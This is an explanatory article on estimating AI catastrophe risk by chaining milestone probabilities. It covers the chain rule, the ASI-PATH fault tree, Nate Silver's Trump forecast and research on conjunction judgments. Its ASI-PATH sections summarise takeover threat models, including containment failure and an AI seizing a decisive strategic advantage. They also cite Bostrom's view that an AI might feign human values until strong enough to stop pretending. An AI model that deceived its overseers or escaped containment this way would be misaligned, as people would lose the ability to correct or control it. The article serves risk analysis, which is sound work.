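# Forecasting AI catastrophe through chains of capability milestones and conditional risks

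## How a chain of milestones produces a risk estimate

A milestone chain is a forecast of AI catastrophe built from estimates about earlier events. The forecaster names events that would come before the catastrophe, such as the first AI able to do all of a programmer's work, and estimates how likely or how soon each one is. The forecaster then combines these estimates into a single probability, or a probability for each year. Catastrophe here usually means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, though definitions vary. Most chains include artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work, and superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

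Forecasters cannot estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, as insurers do with fires. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts often rely on their best guesses because they have little empirical evidence. Splitting the question into stages still requires guesses, but it lets other people dispute them one at a time. The final estimate then also depends on how the forecaster combines them.

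### Milestones, gaps and conditional risks

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to take over all coding, then take over all AI research, and then become superintelligent. Each of these is a milestone, a defined level of AI capability or deployment whose arrival someone could date. The forecaster thinks AI will take over coding in either 2030 or 2034, with equal chances. Those dates and their probabilities make up the milestone's arrival distribution. A real distribution spreads over many years and usually includes some chance that the milestone never arrives. The time between one milestone and the next is a gap, and the forecaster thinks each gap will last either one year or five, with equal chances.

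The forecaster then estimates the chance of catastrophe at each milestone, say 2% when AI takes over coding, 8% when it takes over research and 20% at superintelligence. These are conditional catastrophe probabilities, meaning each is the chance of catastrophe given that the world has reached that milestone without an earlier one. Seen from today, the chance of a catastrophe that starts at superintelligence is below 20%, because one may happen before then.

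### The chain rule

One rule of probability underlies all of these calculations. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

A forecaster might estimate the probability that (A) a company builds an AI able to run a large organisation without supervision, (B) this AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and (C) people fail to stop it. The forecaster gives A 50%, then considers only the futures in which A happens. They give B 50% among those futures, so A and B both happen in 25% of all futures. They then give C 50% among that 25%, so the probability that all three happen is 12.5%.

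The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds exactly for any events, however strongly one depends on another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a two-factor version that multiplies the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the probability that it leads to a permanent loss such as extinction. The paper states that this product requires no independence assumption, and that it is an accounting identity and so provides neither a risk estimate nor a causal argument.

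Independence is needed for a different product, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), in which the forecaster judges each event from today's standpoint and ignores the others. This can differ greatly from the product of conditional probabilities. If three events each have a 50% chance when judged alone, the probability that all three happen can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. At 50%, either all three happen or none do, so B and C are certain once A has happened, and the correct factors are 0.5, 1 and 1. Multiplying 0.5 three times would give 12.5%, a quarter of the correct answer.

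Engineers have long had to condition the probability of one event on the events before it. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and an AND gate in the tree means that the output occurs only if all the inputs do. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of a system that switches in a standby unit after its first failure. The analyst must then treat the second input as "B given the occurrence of A", and must condition any further input on all the preceding events. An analyst can look up what a standby unit does, but an AI forecaster has to imagine a world in which the first two stages have already gone badly and ask what else would probably be true there, which is much harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by splitting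 it into many stages with middling probabilities. Much of the argument over this fallacy is about whether people manage to condition each stage on the earlier ones.

### Conjunctive and cumulative chains

In the story of the unsupervised AI, catastrophe requires every stage to go wrong. This is a conjunctive chain, so each stage that is less than certain to go wrong lowers the probability of catastrophe. Three stages at 50% each give 12.5%, and a fourth at 50% reduces that to 6.25%.

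The three milestones work the other way. Suppose all of them arrive. Humanity has to get past each one, so the forecaster multiplies the chances of survival and subtracts from one:

1 − 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.80 = 27.9%.

In this cumulative chain, each stage reached adds its own chance of catastrophe. The coding milestone adds 2%. Automated research adds 8% of the 98% of futures in which no catastrophe has yet occurred, or 7.8%, and superintelligence adds 20% of the remaining 90.2%, or 18.0%. A fourth milestone with a 20% risk would raise the total to 42.3%.

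The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes models in which a disaster requires several conditions together (conjunctive) from models in which any one of them is enough (disjunctive). In a conjunctive model, the disaster can be no more likely than its least likely condition, while in a disjunctive model it is at least as likely as its most likely one. The entry lists Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which has six premises, as conjunctive and an essay by Nate Soares as disjunctive. Both kinds of model are simplifications, according to the entry, because a real disaster might follow from two conditions together or from a third alone.

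The two calculations are more similar than they look, because a cumulative chain is a conjunctive chain for survival, in which humanity survives only if it passes every stage. The choice of stages therefore has some influence on the estimate. If forecasters assign similar probabilities to the stages out of habit, a longer list of things that must go wrong lowers the estimated risk, and a longer list of things that must go right raises it.

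If the probabilities are correct, describing the same event in more detail does not change the total. For example, the 50% chance that people fail to stop the AI can be split into the chance that the first attempt to shut it down fails and the chance that every later attempt fails as well. If the first step has a probability of 80%, the second must have a probability of 62.5% given that the first has failed, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The chain now has four hurdles, and its total is still 12.5%. Similarly, a 20% risk at superintelligence could become two successive periods with a risk of about 10.6% each, since the probability of surviving both is 80%. A forecaster who instead assigned 20% to each period would raise the risk of that stage to 36% without having learned anything about AI.

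So if describing the same events in more detail changes the total, at least one of the two sets of inputs is wrong, though the arithmetic alone can't show which. The forecaster may have chosen the new inputs carelessly, or the detail may have exposed an obstacle that the first, quick estimate missed. Adding a fourth milestone that extends the chain, however, ought to raise the total, because catastrophe at any of four milestones is a broader event than catastrophe at any of the first three.

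### From stages to years

The date of each milestone after the first is the previous milestone's date plus a gap. In the example, AI takes over research in 2031 at the earliest (2030 plus one year) and in 2039 at the latest (2034 plus five). If the starting date and the two gaps are independent of one another, superintelligence has a one in eight chance of arriving in 2032, three in eight in 2036, three in eight in 2040, and one in eight in 2044.

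The forecaster can now draw a dated risk curve, the probability that catastrophe has happened, or become unavoidable, by each year. For year t it is a sum over the milestones:

risk by year t = sum of [P(the milestone arrives by t) × P(catastrophe starts at that milestone)].

The chances that catastrophe starts at each milestone are the contributions calculated earlier: 2%, 7.8% and 18.0%. These already account for the chance that catastrophe started at an earlier milestone, so the arrival dates must assume that it didn't. Otherwise the forecaster would count survival twice. The sum also assumes that catastrophe starts as soon as a milestone arrives, so any delay would have to be added as a separate gap.

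| By the end of | All coding automated | All AI research automated | Superintelligence | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 2032 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 5.2% |
| 2036 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 16.9% |
| 2040 | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 25.6% |
| 2044 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.9% |

The curve levels off at 27.9%, the same risk as in the undated chain, because every milestone eventually arrives. If superintelligence had only a 70% chance of ever arriving, the curve would level off at about 22.5%.

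Dependence between the dates changes the shape of the risk curve even when it doesn't change its end point. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast throughout (coding in 2030, then one year between milestones) or slow throughout (coding in 2034, then five years between milestones). The first date and each gap have the same individual probabilities as before. But the risk by 2032 is now 13.9% instead of 5.2%, because an early first milestone guarantees that the others follow quickly. By 2040, the risk is lower than before, at 18.9% instead of 25.6%.

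The formula also multiplies a date term by a risk term, which is valid only if the risk at a milestone is the same whenever the milestone arrives. Suppose a single milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040, with a risk of 30% if it arrives in 2030 and 10% if it arrives in 2040. The average risk is 20%, which is the correct total by 2040. Multiplying this average by the 50% chance of arrival by 2035 gives a 10% risk by 2035, but the correct figure is 15%, because any arrival by then carries the 30% risk. The correct method is to multiply the probability of each possible date by the risk at that date and add up the results. Similarly, if a short gap between milestones leaves less time to find the faults in one generation of AI before the next arrives, the length of the gap should affect the risk estimate as well as the dates.

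An earlier arrival date could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, give a reason for each possibility in the case of AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. If people build it earlier, they will have had less opportunity to work out a safe design. But earlier hardware and programming languages might make the self-improvement slower and easier to contain.

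### An early explicit chain

Barrett and Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute call their model ASI-PATH, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Its scenario has five steps. Humans create a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. The seed AI goes through a takeoff, a run of successively more intelligent AIs. The takeoff ends in one or more superintelligences. These gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. They then use it to cause a global catastrophe.

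The model turns this story into a fault tree. Near the top, AND gates join six conditions, so catastrophe needs all of them:

1. Superintelligence through takeoff is possible.
2. Humans create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The conditions so far form a conjunctive chain. Further down, the tree branches because some conditions can come about in several ways. For example, the seed AI could be a novel design, a complete emulation of a human brain, or something else. These options feed into an OR gate, whose output occurs if at least one input does. Its probability is calculated as in a cumulative chain, as one minus the probability that every branch fails. The brain-emulation branch uses an AND gate because it requires scanning a brain, translating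 the scan into digital form, and running the simulation. Failure of each approach to making the AI's goals safe is another OR gate. An approach fails if nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens.

In two places, Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to draw and wrote "AND/OR?". One of them concerns safety measures built in before launch and safety measures taken during takeoff. If either set of measures would be sufficient, the gate should be AND, because both must fail before the AI's goals are unsafe; if the AI needs both, it should be OR, because one failure is enough. If each set independently has a 30% chance of failing, the probability of unsafe goals is 9% with an AND gate and 51% with an OR gate, and a more careful estimate of the 30% would not show which gate is correct.

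The 2016 paper gives no probabilities, explaining that many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) tried out some. It drew on a published disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which bears on three of the six conditions, and set the probabilities of the other three to 1 for convenience.

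Bostrom thinks a moderately intelligent AI might pretend to share human values until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Goertzel thinks such an AI would find the deception too hard to keep up, so people would catch the problem early. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI values that humans would want, and about what happens if people fail. Bostrom expects the AI to protect whatever goals it has, while Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on a universal value system. Neither man gave probabilities for these positions, so Baum and colleagues assigned them based on their own reading. They then weighted the positions by their own view of the arguments.

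| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.905 |

The product of the last column is about 0.25. Bostrom's positions alone give 0.51, Goertzel's alone give 0.10, and equal weights at every stage give 0.26.

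The 0.26 comes from weighting the experts stage by stage, as if being right on one question had no bearing on being right on the next. This allows for Bostrom being right about deception while Goertzel is right about values, which lowers the result. Someone who thinks that one of them is right about everything, with equal chances for each, should instead average their two totals, which gives 0.31. The difference is modest here, with three stages and two experts.

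The 0.25 estimate is a worked example, and Baum and colleagues attach heavy caveats to it. They had no justification for setting three conditions to 1, and they think the creation of a seed AI is far from guaranteed, so 0.25 is probably too high. Both experts might also be wrong, and allowing for other views could move the total almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

The chain is still useful for thinking about remedies, because a single measure can affect two stages at once. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes containment more likely to hold, but it may also prevent the AI from learning human values through contact with people. If strict confinement lowered the first value in the table from 0.51 to 0.40 but raised the second from 0.55 to 0.70, the overall estimate would hardly change.

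Explicit chains like this remain uncommon. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the same basic procedure, in which analysts map the paths to failure and assign a probability to each step. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, found that work on catastrophic AI risk still typically handles uncertainty through narrative or multiple scenarios instead of explicit probabilities.

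### Catastrophes outside the chain

A chain's total covers only the catastrophes that pass through its stages. ASI-PATH has catch-all branches lower down, such as "other seed AI", but none at the top, so it leaves out any disaster without a takeoff or world domination. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) argues that an AI could do terrible harm with only a "major" advantage, enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, rather than a decisive one. If containment were certain to prevent every AI from achieving world domination, the six-way product would be zero, but the danger Sotala describes would remain. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a risk even less like a takeover, in which a series of smaller, connected disruptions gradually pushes society past critical thresholds.

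The definition of catastrophe also excludes some routes. Barrett and Baum assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, though they admit this is contestable. If it were counted as one, the chain would end after the third condition, and the 2017 figures would give 0.51 instead of 0.25.

The full accounting has a second term:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe through the chain) + P(catastrophe, but not through the chain).

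Sienicki and Sienicki include such a term for futures in which people permanently lose their influence through gradual institutional change, without any sudden disaster, and they point out that leaving it out means assuming its probability is zero. Using pessimistic inputs elsewhere in the chain is a poor substitute for including the term. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on low-probability, high-stakes risks, warns that conservative estimates are not enough when the theory, the model or the calculation may itself be wrong. Raising other numbers to make up for a missing route also attributes the danger to the wrong stages, and so points towards the wrong precautions.

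The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses bounding analyses for possible sources of risk that an assessment leaves out. An AI forecaster can similarly put a rough upper limit on the risk from routes outside the chain. If the chain gives a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe by some other route in the remaining 87.5% of futures is at most 5%, the total is at most 16.9%.

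## Nate Silver's six-stage forecast of Donald Trump's defeat

In August 2015, when Donald Trump was leading the polls for the Republican presidential nomination, the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" on his website FiveThirtyEight. Silver, who had called all 50 states correctly in the 2012 presidential race, listed six stages that Trump had to survive to win the nomination and put his chance of surviving them all at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following summer. People who debate conjunctive forecasts about AI still cite Silver's forecast because Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, used it to explain the multiple-stage fallacy.

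### The forecast and Silver's account of the error

Republicans choose their candidate through a series of state votes that award delegates, and a majority of delegates at the party's convention settles the nomination. An entry on the explanatory website Arbital, *Multiple stage fallacy*, lists Silver's six stages, and Peter Bruce describes two of them, heightened scrutiny and the endgame, in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*:

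1. Free-for-all, the crowded opening of the campaign.
2. Heightened scrutiny, when voters start to focus on each candidate's strengths and weaknesses.
3. Iowa and New Hampshire, the first states to vote.
4. Winnowing, when weaker candidates drop out.
5. Delegate accumulation.
6. Endgame, when party leaders might do everything they can to block the nomination.

According to Bruce, Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied the six probabilities, which gives 0.5⁶, or 1.56%, rounded to 2%. In the Arbital entry, however, Silver gave Trump 50% "at best" at each stage, which would make 2% an upper limit.

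Silver slowly raised his estimate of Trump's chances from about 5% in September (Shenk, 2016, *Democracy's Revenge*) to 12% or 13% in early January (Morris, 2016, *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*). Iowa had not yet voted, so at least four stages remained, and the original 50% chance per stage implied at most a 6.25% chance of passing them all. To get 12% or 13% from four stages, each needs a probability of about 60%. Silver was therefore giving Trump better odds in the later stages than his original forecast had, though these were still too low.

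In May 2016, Silver published a long post-mortem in which he wrote, "We made a big mistake," as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. His early forecasts had been educated guesses, made without a statistical model. Morris reports that Silver saw too little historical data to build one, since the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. In an interview with WNYC Studios that March, Silver had put the number of past contests between 10 and 15. In Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling* (2017), he said his team had been "winging it". He thought dismissing Trump in June 2015 was forgivable, but he was more critical of those, himself included, who still did so in November, after Trump had survived months of trouble. Silver's team had set aside primary polls that showed Trump ahead all along.

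Silver also offered a better starting estimate of 10–12%. According to a reader's comment on a blog post by the election forecaster Sam Wang, this came from counting six to eight earlier candidates whom Silver considered comparable to Trump, all of whom lost. Someone who initially treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees *n* failures in a row, should give the next candidate a chance of 1/(*n* + 2), which is 12.5% after six failures and 10% after eight. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, doubted that the new range meant much, because it was high enough to reduce Silver's embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. Wang suspected that nobody would have heard of it if Trump had lost.

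None of these explanations mentions the multiplication. Yudkowsky's criticism starts there.

### Updating on stages already passed

When Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast in March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%, while Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied 25%.

Yudkowsky thinks Silver's main mistake was not conditioning the later stages on the earlier ones. He guesses that Silver imagined the Trump of August 2015, a candidate Silver thought weak, trying to collect delegates the following spring. To apply the chain rule, Silver needed to imagine a Trump who had already been beating the field for months. Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule may not be enough, because a forecaster who imagines four surprising victories will probably change their mind less than one who sees them happen.

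An invented candidate shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the candidate is strong and passes each stage with probability 0.9, and a 90% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with probability 0.45. Nobody can tell which in advance. The chance of passing the first stage is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 49.5%,

which is practically Silver's coin flip. A forecaster who uses this figure for all six stages gets 0.495⁶, or 1.5%. The correct calculation works out each possibility separately and then combines them:

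0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ = 6.1%.

The shortcut's answer is too low by a factor of four. Its 49.5% is right for the first stage but too low for later ones, because each pass is evidence that the candidate is strong. A strong candidate is twice as likely as a weak one to pass a stage, so each pass doubles the odds that the candidate is strong, from 1 to 9 at the start to 2 to 9 after one stage, 4 to 9 after two, and so on.

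| Stages already passed | Chance that the candidate is strong | Chance of passing the next stage | Chance, seen from the start, of getting past that stage too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 53.2% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 58.8% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 47.1% | 66.2% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 73.8% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 78.0% | 80.1% | 6.1% |

After the candidate passes four stages, the chance of passing the last two is 59%. This estimate is much closer to the market's 74% than to Silver's 25%, and it uses only the fact that the candidate kept winning.

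The candidate's strength is a hidden common cause of success at every stage. In this example, winning one stage is evidence of that strength but does not itself help the candidate win the next. The possibility that the candidate is strong accounts for 5.3 percentage points of the 6.1% forecast. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how likely the forecaster is to have misjudged the candidate from the beginning, a probability that the list of six stages leaves out.

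In real campaigns, the result of one stage can also directly affect the next. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point to momentum, in which a win itself makes the next win easier. They argue that even a rough estimate has to allow for this dependence, because its strength is unknown and it can dominate the result. Bruce notes that success at one stage may instead reduce the odds at the next, as it would if a front-runner's victories persuaded his opponents to unite.

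Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam also object that all 17 candidates faced hurdles much like Trump's. If each candidate had a 50% chance at each of six stages, each would have a 1.56% chance of winning. Those chances add up to only about 27%, when one of the 17 was almost certain to win. The 50% odds therefore cannot be right for the whole field, although 2% could still have been right for Trump if his rivals had better odds. Silver would have needed to justify giving them better odds, since they were behind Trump in the polls.

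Correcting the last two stages does not make Trump a favourite in August 2015. If the first four stages keep their 50% each and the last two together get the market's 74% instead of 25%, the total rises from 1.6% to 4.6%. The Arbital entry accepts that a low initial estimate may have been reasonable, but objects to the 25% for the last two stages.

### Alternative routes and middling probabilities

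Yudkowsky next argues that people who list stages often forget that there may be a way around one of them. He did not think this had mattered much to Silver's forecast. The Arbital entry, though, points out that Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so the endgame never took place. Suppose that Trump, once through delegate accumulation, has a 50% chance of holding a secure majority and otherwise faces a convention fight with even odds. His chance of getting past the endgame is then 75%, which raises the six-stage total from 1.6% to 2.3%.

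The forecast also depends on what counts as passing a stage. Trump lost Iowa and won New Hampshire, and whether he survived that stage depends on how badly a candidate has to do before the nomination is out of reach. Multiplying the stage probabilities assumes that failure at any one stage would have ended Trump's campaign, which Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam doubt.

Yudkowsky thinks people tend to assign middling probabilities to stages, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more of them. Bruce calls Silver's choice of six stages arbitrary. At 50% per stage, four stages would have given 6.25% and seven would have given 0.8%.

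If an event has a 50% chance and someone divides it into six equally difficult stages, each stage needs a conditional probability of 89%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% can't get a total higher than 26%, whatever the evidence. Yudkowsky thinks warnings about overconfidence make this worse. The market price in March 2016 implied something like 90% for collecting the delegates and 80% for winning the convention after that, and he suspects that both would have sounded reckless without a market to back them up. He advises avoiding this style of reasoning altogether. Experiments can test whether people really do give lower totals when someone splits an event up for them. Critics have since made the same charge against AI forecasts, including Joe Carlsmith's six premises.

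### Kaufman's reply and the "fallacy fallacy"

In his post, Yudkowsky also attacked a chain of probabilities about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Jeff Kaufman had listed what could go wrong, given each failure a probability, and concluded that revival was unlikely. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

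Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered that he had conditioned his estimates and had said so in a footnote. His probability that the cryonics company would go out of business, for example, assumed that society had not already collapsed. He said he had left out alternative routes because he knew of none that mattered. He put the chance of reviving the body itself, instead of scanning the brain and simulating it, below 0.1% because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

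He conceded that his first version had so many catch-all categories that "other reasons" alone had a 75% chance of defeating the plan, a problem he corrected in a later version. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and absorb what they would imply, and he accepted this as a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. He had tried to do so in his own estimates, though. For example, he put a low probability on simulating him costing too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

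A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out a common cause that Kaufman may have missed. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival technology more likely. The commenter therefore thought that nine in ten of the later failure probabilities should be lower. Making such adjustments properly for about thirty events is hard. Kaufman avoided the basic mistake of multiplying unconditional probabilities, but his list doesn't show whether he updated far enough.

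Kaufman thinks the method is generally good. Businesses use it to predict what share of the people who see an advertisement will end up buying, by estimating the share who get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But a business can measure each step on the people who actually reached it, who are already the keener ones, so its figures take the earlier steps into account. Silver had to make that adjustment by judgment, for a candidate with few precedents.

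Other defenders of chains joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. They argue that if a chain gives the wrong answer, the forecaster must have put in a wrong number or treated an optional stage as necessary. This is correct, and Yudkowsky's own diagnoses are all about inputs, but it doesn't settle whether the inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the right probability for each of six stages is 70% and a cautious forecaster gives each 60%, the total is 4.7% instead of 11.8%. Errors that were as often too high as too low would partly cancel. Several readers of Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "fallacy" makes it easy to skip this question, because a critic can object to a list of stages without saying which number is wrong.

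### What one failed forecast can show

Trump's nomination is moderate evidence for a higher estimate, such as 12%, because it was six times as likely if the true chance was 12% as if it was 2%. It doesn't prove that 2% was too low, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The nomination is stronger evidence about the estimate than about the method. Many commentators who never listed any stages also dismissed Trump in 2015, so the stages can't be the whole reason for the mistake.

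Silver's forecast is also famous because it failed. If he had written the same article about each of the 17 candidates, 16 of the forecasts would have looked sound and nobody would be discussing them.

The comparison between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it tests the late stages separately and does not depend on who won. But Silver's lower number has more than one possible explanation. He told WNYC Studios that he had expected the party's elites to find a way to stop Trump because so much was at stake for them. If he thought they would fight harder as Trump came closer to winning, 50% for the late stages may have been a considered conditional probability. His mistake would then have been misjudging Republican politicians, which applying the chain rule correctly would not have prevented. Yudkowsky says only that Silver was "probably" picturing the wrong Trump.

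Kaufman asked for more examples, successes as well as failures, before anyone called the method a fallacy. One commenter relayed a recollection from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns people whose forecasting record had been measured. A fair test would need many multi-stage forecasts with every conditional probability recorded in advance, along with direct estimates of the same final events from people who had not seen the stages. The probabilities for later stages could then be checked against the cases that reached those stages.

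## Experiments on whether splitting an event raises or lowers its estimated probability

Yudkowsky objects to Silver's forecast partly because he thinks people underestimate an event's probability when they split it into stages. In most experiments since the 1960s on events with several parts, people overestimated the probability of the combination. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the participants usually judged the combination by intuition, whereas Silver multiplied the probabilities of the stages. But it does mean that a correct product can seem far too low.

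### Bets and spinners

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that people's estimates for a series are too close to the probabilities of the individual events in it. They overestimated the probability of conjunctions, in which every event has to happen, and underestimated the probability of disjunctions, in which one is enough.

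Seven independent events that each have a 90% chance will all happen only 47.8% of the time. Someone whose estimate stays near 90% would still bet on all seven happening rather than on a coin toss, even though the coin gives slightly better odds. If each event has a 10% chance instead, at least one will happen 52.2% of the time, but the same person would bet on the coin because their estimate stays near 10%.

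Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, extended this work using pictures of spinners. Participants judged 12 sets of three partly black spinners, estimating the probability that all three arrows would stop on black. The correct answers were 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%. Only 22% of participants kept all 12 estimates at or below the chance of the least likely spinner. Even the 45% who broke this limit no more than twice gave estimates averaging at least 1% for the sets with a correct answer of 0.2%. One group read that the spinners would turn one at a time, each only if the previous one had stopped on black. A chain of stages works the same way, but this description didn't improve the estimates. Showing percentages instead of pictures didn't help either, as 16 of the 36 people who saw them broke the limit in at least ten of the 12 sets.

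Fischhoff also asked for the chance that at least one of the 12 sets would come up all black. This time the answers were too low, given the probabilities the same people had just assigned to the individual sets.

Participants judged single spinners fairly accurately, so most of them would probably have done better to multiply their own estimates for the three spinners, which would have corrected a bias. But the spinners were independent, and anyone could see each one's probability from how much of it was black. Neither was true of Silver's stages.

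One explanation for both errors is that people take a rough average. *Naive probability* (2015) develops this idea into a theory and reports that people's estimates for real possible events broke the rules of probability in the ways the theory predicted. The average of two events' probabilities is never below the true chance that both happen and never above the chance that at least one does. Averaging would also make people insensitive to the length of a chain. Adding a fourth 50% stage to a chain of three should halve the probability that every stage happens, but the average stays at 50%.

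### The conjunction fallacy

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes rate a combination above all of its parts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 96 students about a runner whose best time for the mile was 4:06. Nearly half thought he was more likely to both run a fast second half and finish in under four minutes than to achieve either of those outcomes considered separately.

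Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. When 142 undergraduates were asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake of judging a conjunction more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. They thought people judge by how well each option fits the description of Linda, and adding feminism improves the fit.

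The experiment closest to AI forecasting involved 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Students made a similar mistake when they judged possible disasters in 1983. They gave 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a flood of that size caused by a Californian earthquake.

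Tversky and Kahneman suspect that when people estimate how likely a cause and its effect are to occur together, they find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. This would pull their estimate of P(A) × P(B given A) up towards P(B given A). A survey problem supports this explanation. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. For another group, the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, which removed the link between age and illness, and only 29% made the error.

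Knowing the subject did little to prevent this mistake. In a study of 103 hospital doctors, an average of 91% ranked a likely symptom together with an unlikely one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. Statistical training helped more. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the mistake in the Linda problem when they answered on a rating scale.

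Some critics blame the wording, because a reader might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make the popular answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman checked for a similar misreading among the doctors, and 60 of 62 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one. Later experiments with bets and unambiguous wording produced the fallacy about as often as ordinary probability questions did. But people make far fewer of these errors when asked for numbers of people instead of probabilities, so forecasters might benefit from asking in how many of 100 futures each stage would happen.

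The Istanbul result proves that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. The invasion story may have led one group to an estimate that was too high, at 0.47%. Or the other group may never have thought of Poland, in which case 0.14% was too low. A detailed story about AI could likewise persuade readers too easily, or alert them to a real danger they had missed.

### Missing causes and support theory

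Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found in *Fault trees* that people often miss causes. They used a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group of 93 people saw six named categories, such as battery and ignition problems, plus "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category caused (figures from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). Other groups saw a diagram with three of the six categories missing. If they had allowed for the gaps, they would have raised their estimate for "other" to include the missing causes.

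| Group shown the shorter diagram | People | Categories missing | "Other" | "Other" if it absorbed the missing causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience and did only a little better than the students. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. Similarly, a forecaster who leaves out some routes to AI catastrophe may underestimate the total probability, even with a catch-all category for the rest.

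Later researchers found the same underestimate but disagreed about why it happens. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested whether people can't think of the missing causes, are unsure what each category covers, or trust the diagram to include whatever matters. If trust were the explanation, the low figure for "other" would be a reasonable inference from a misleading diagram. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still didn't adjust fully.

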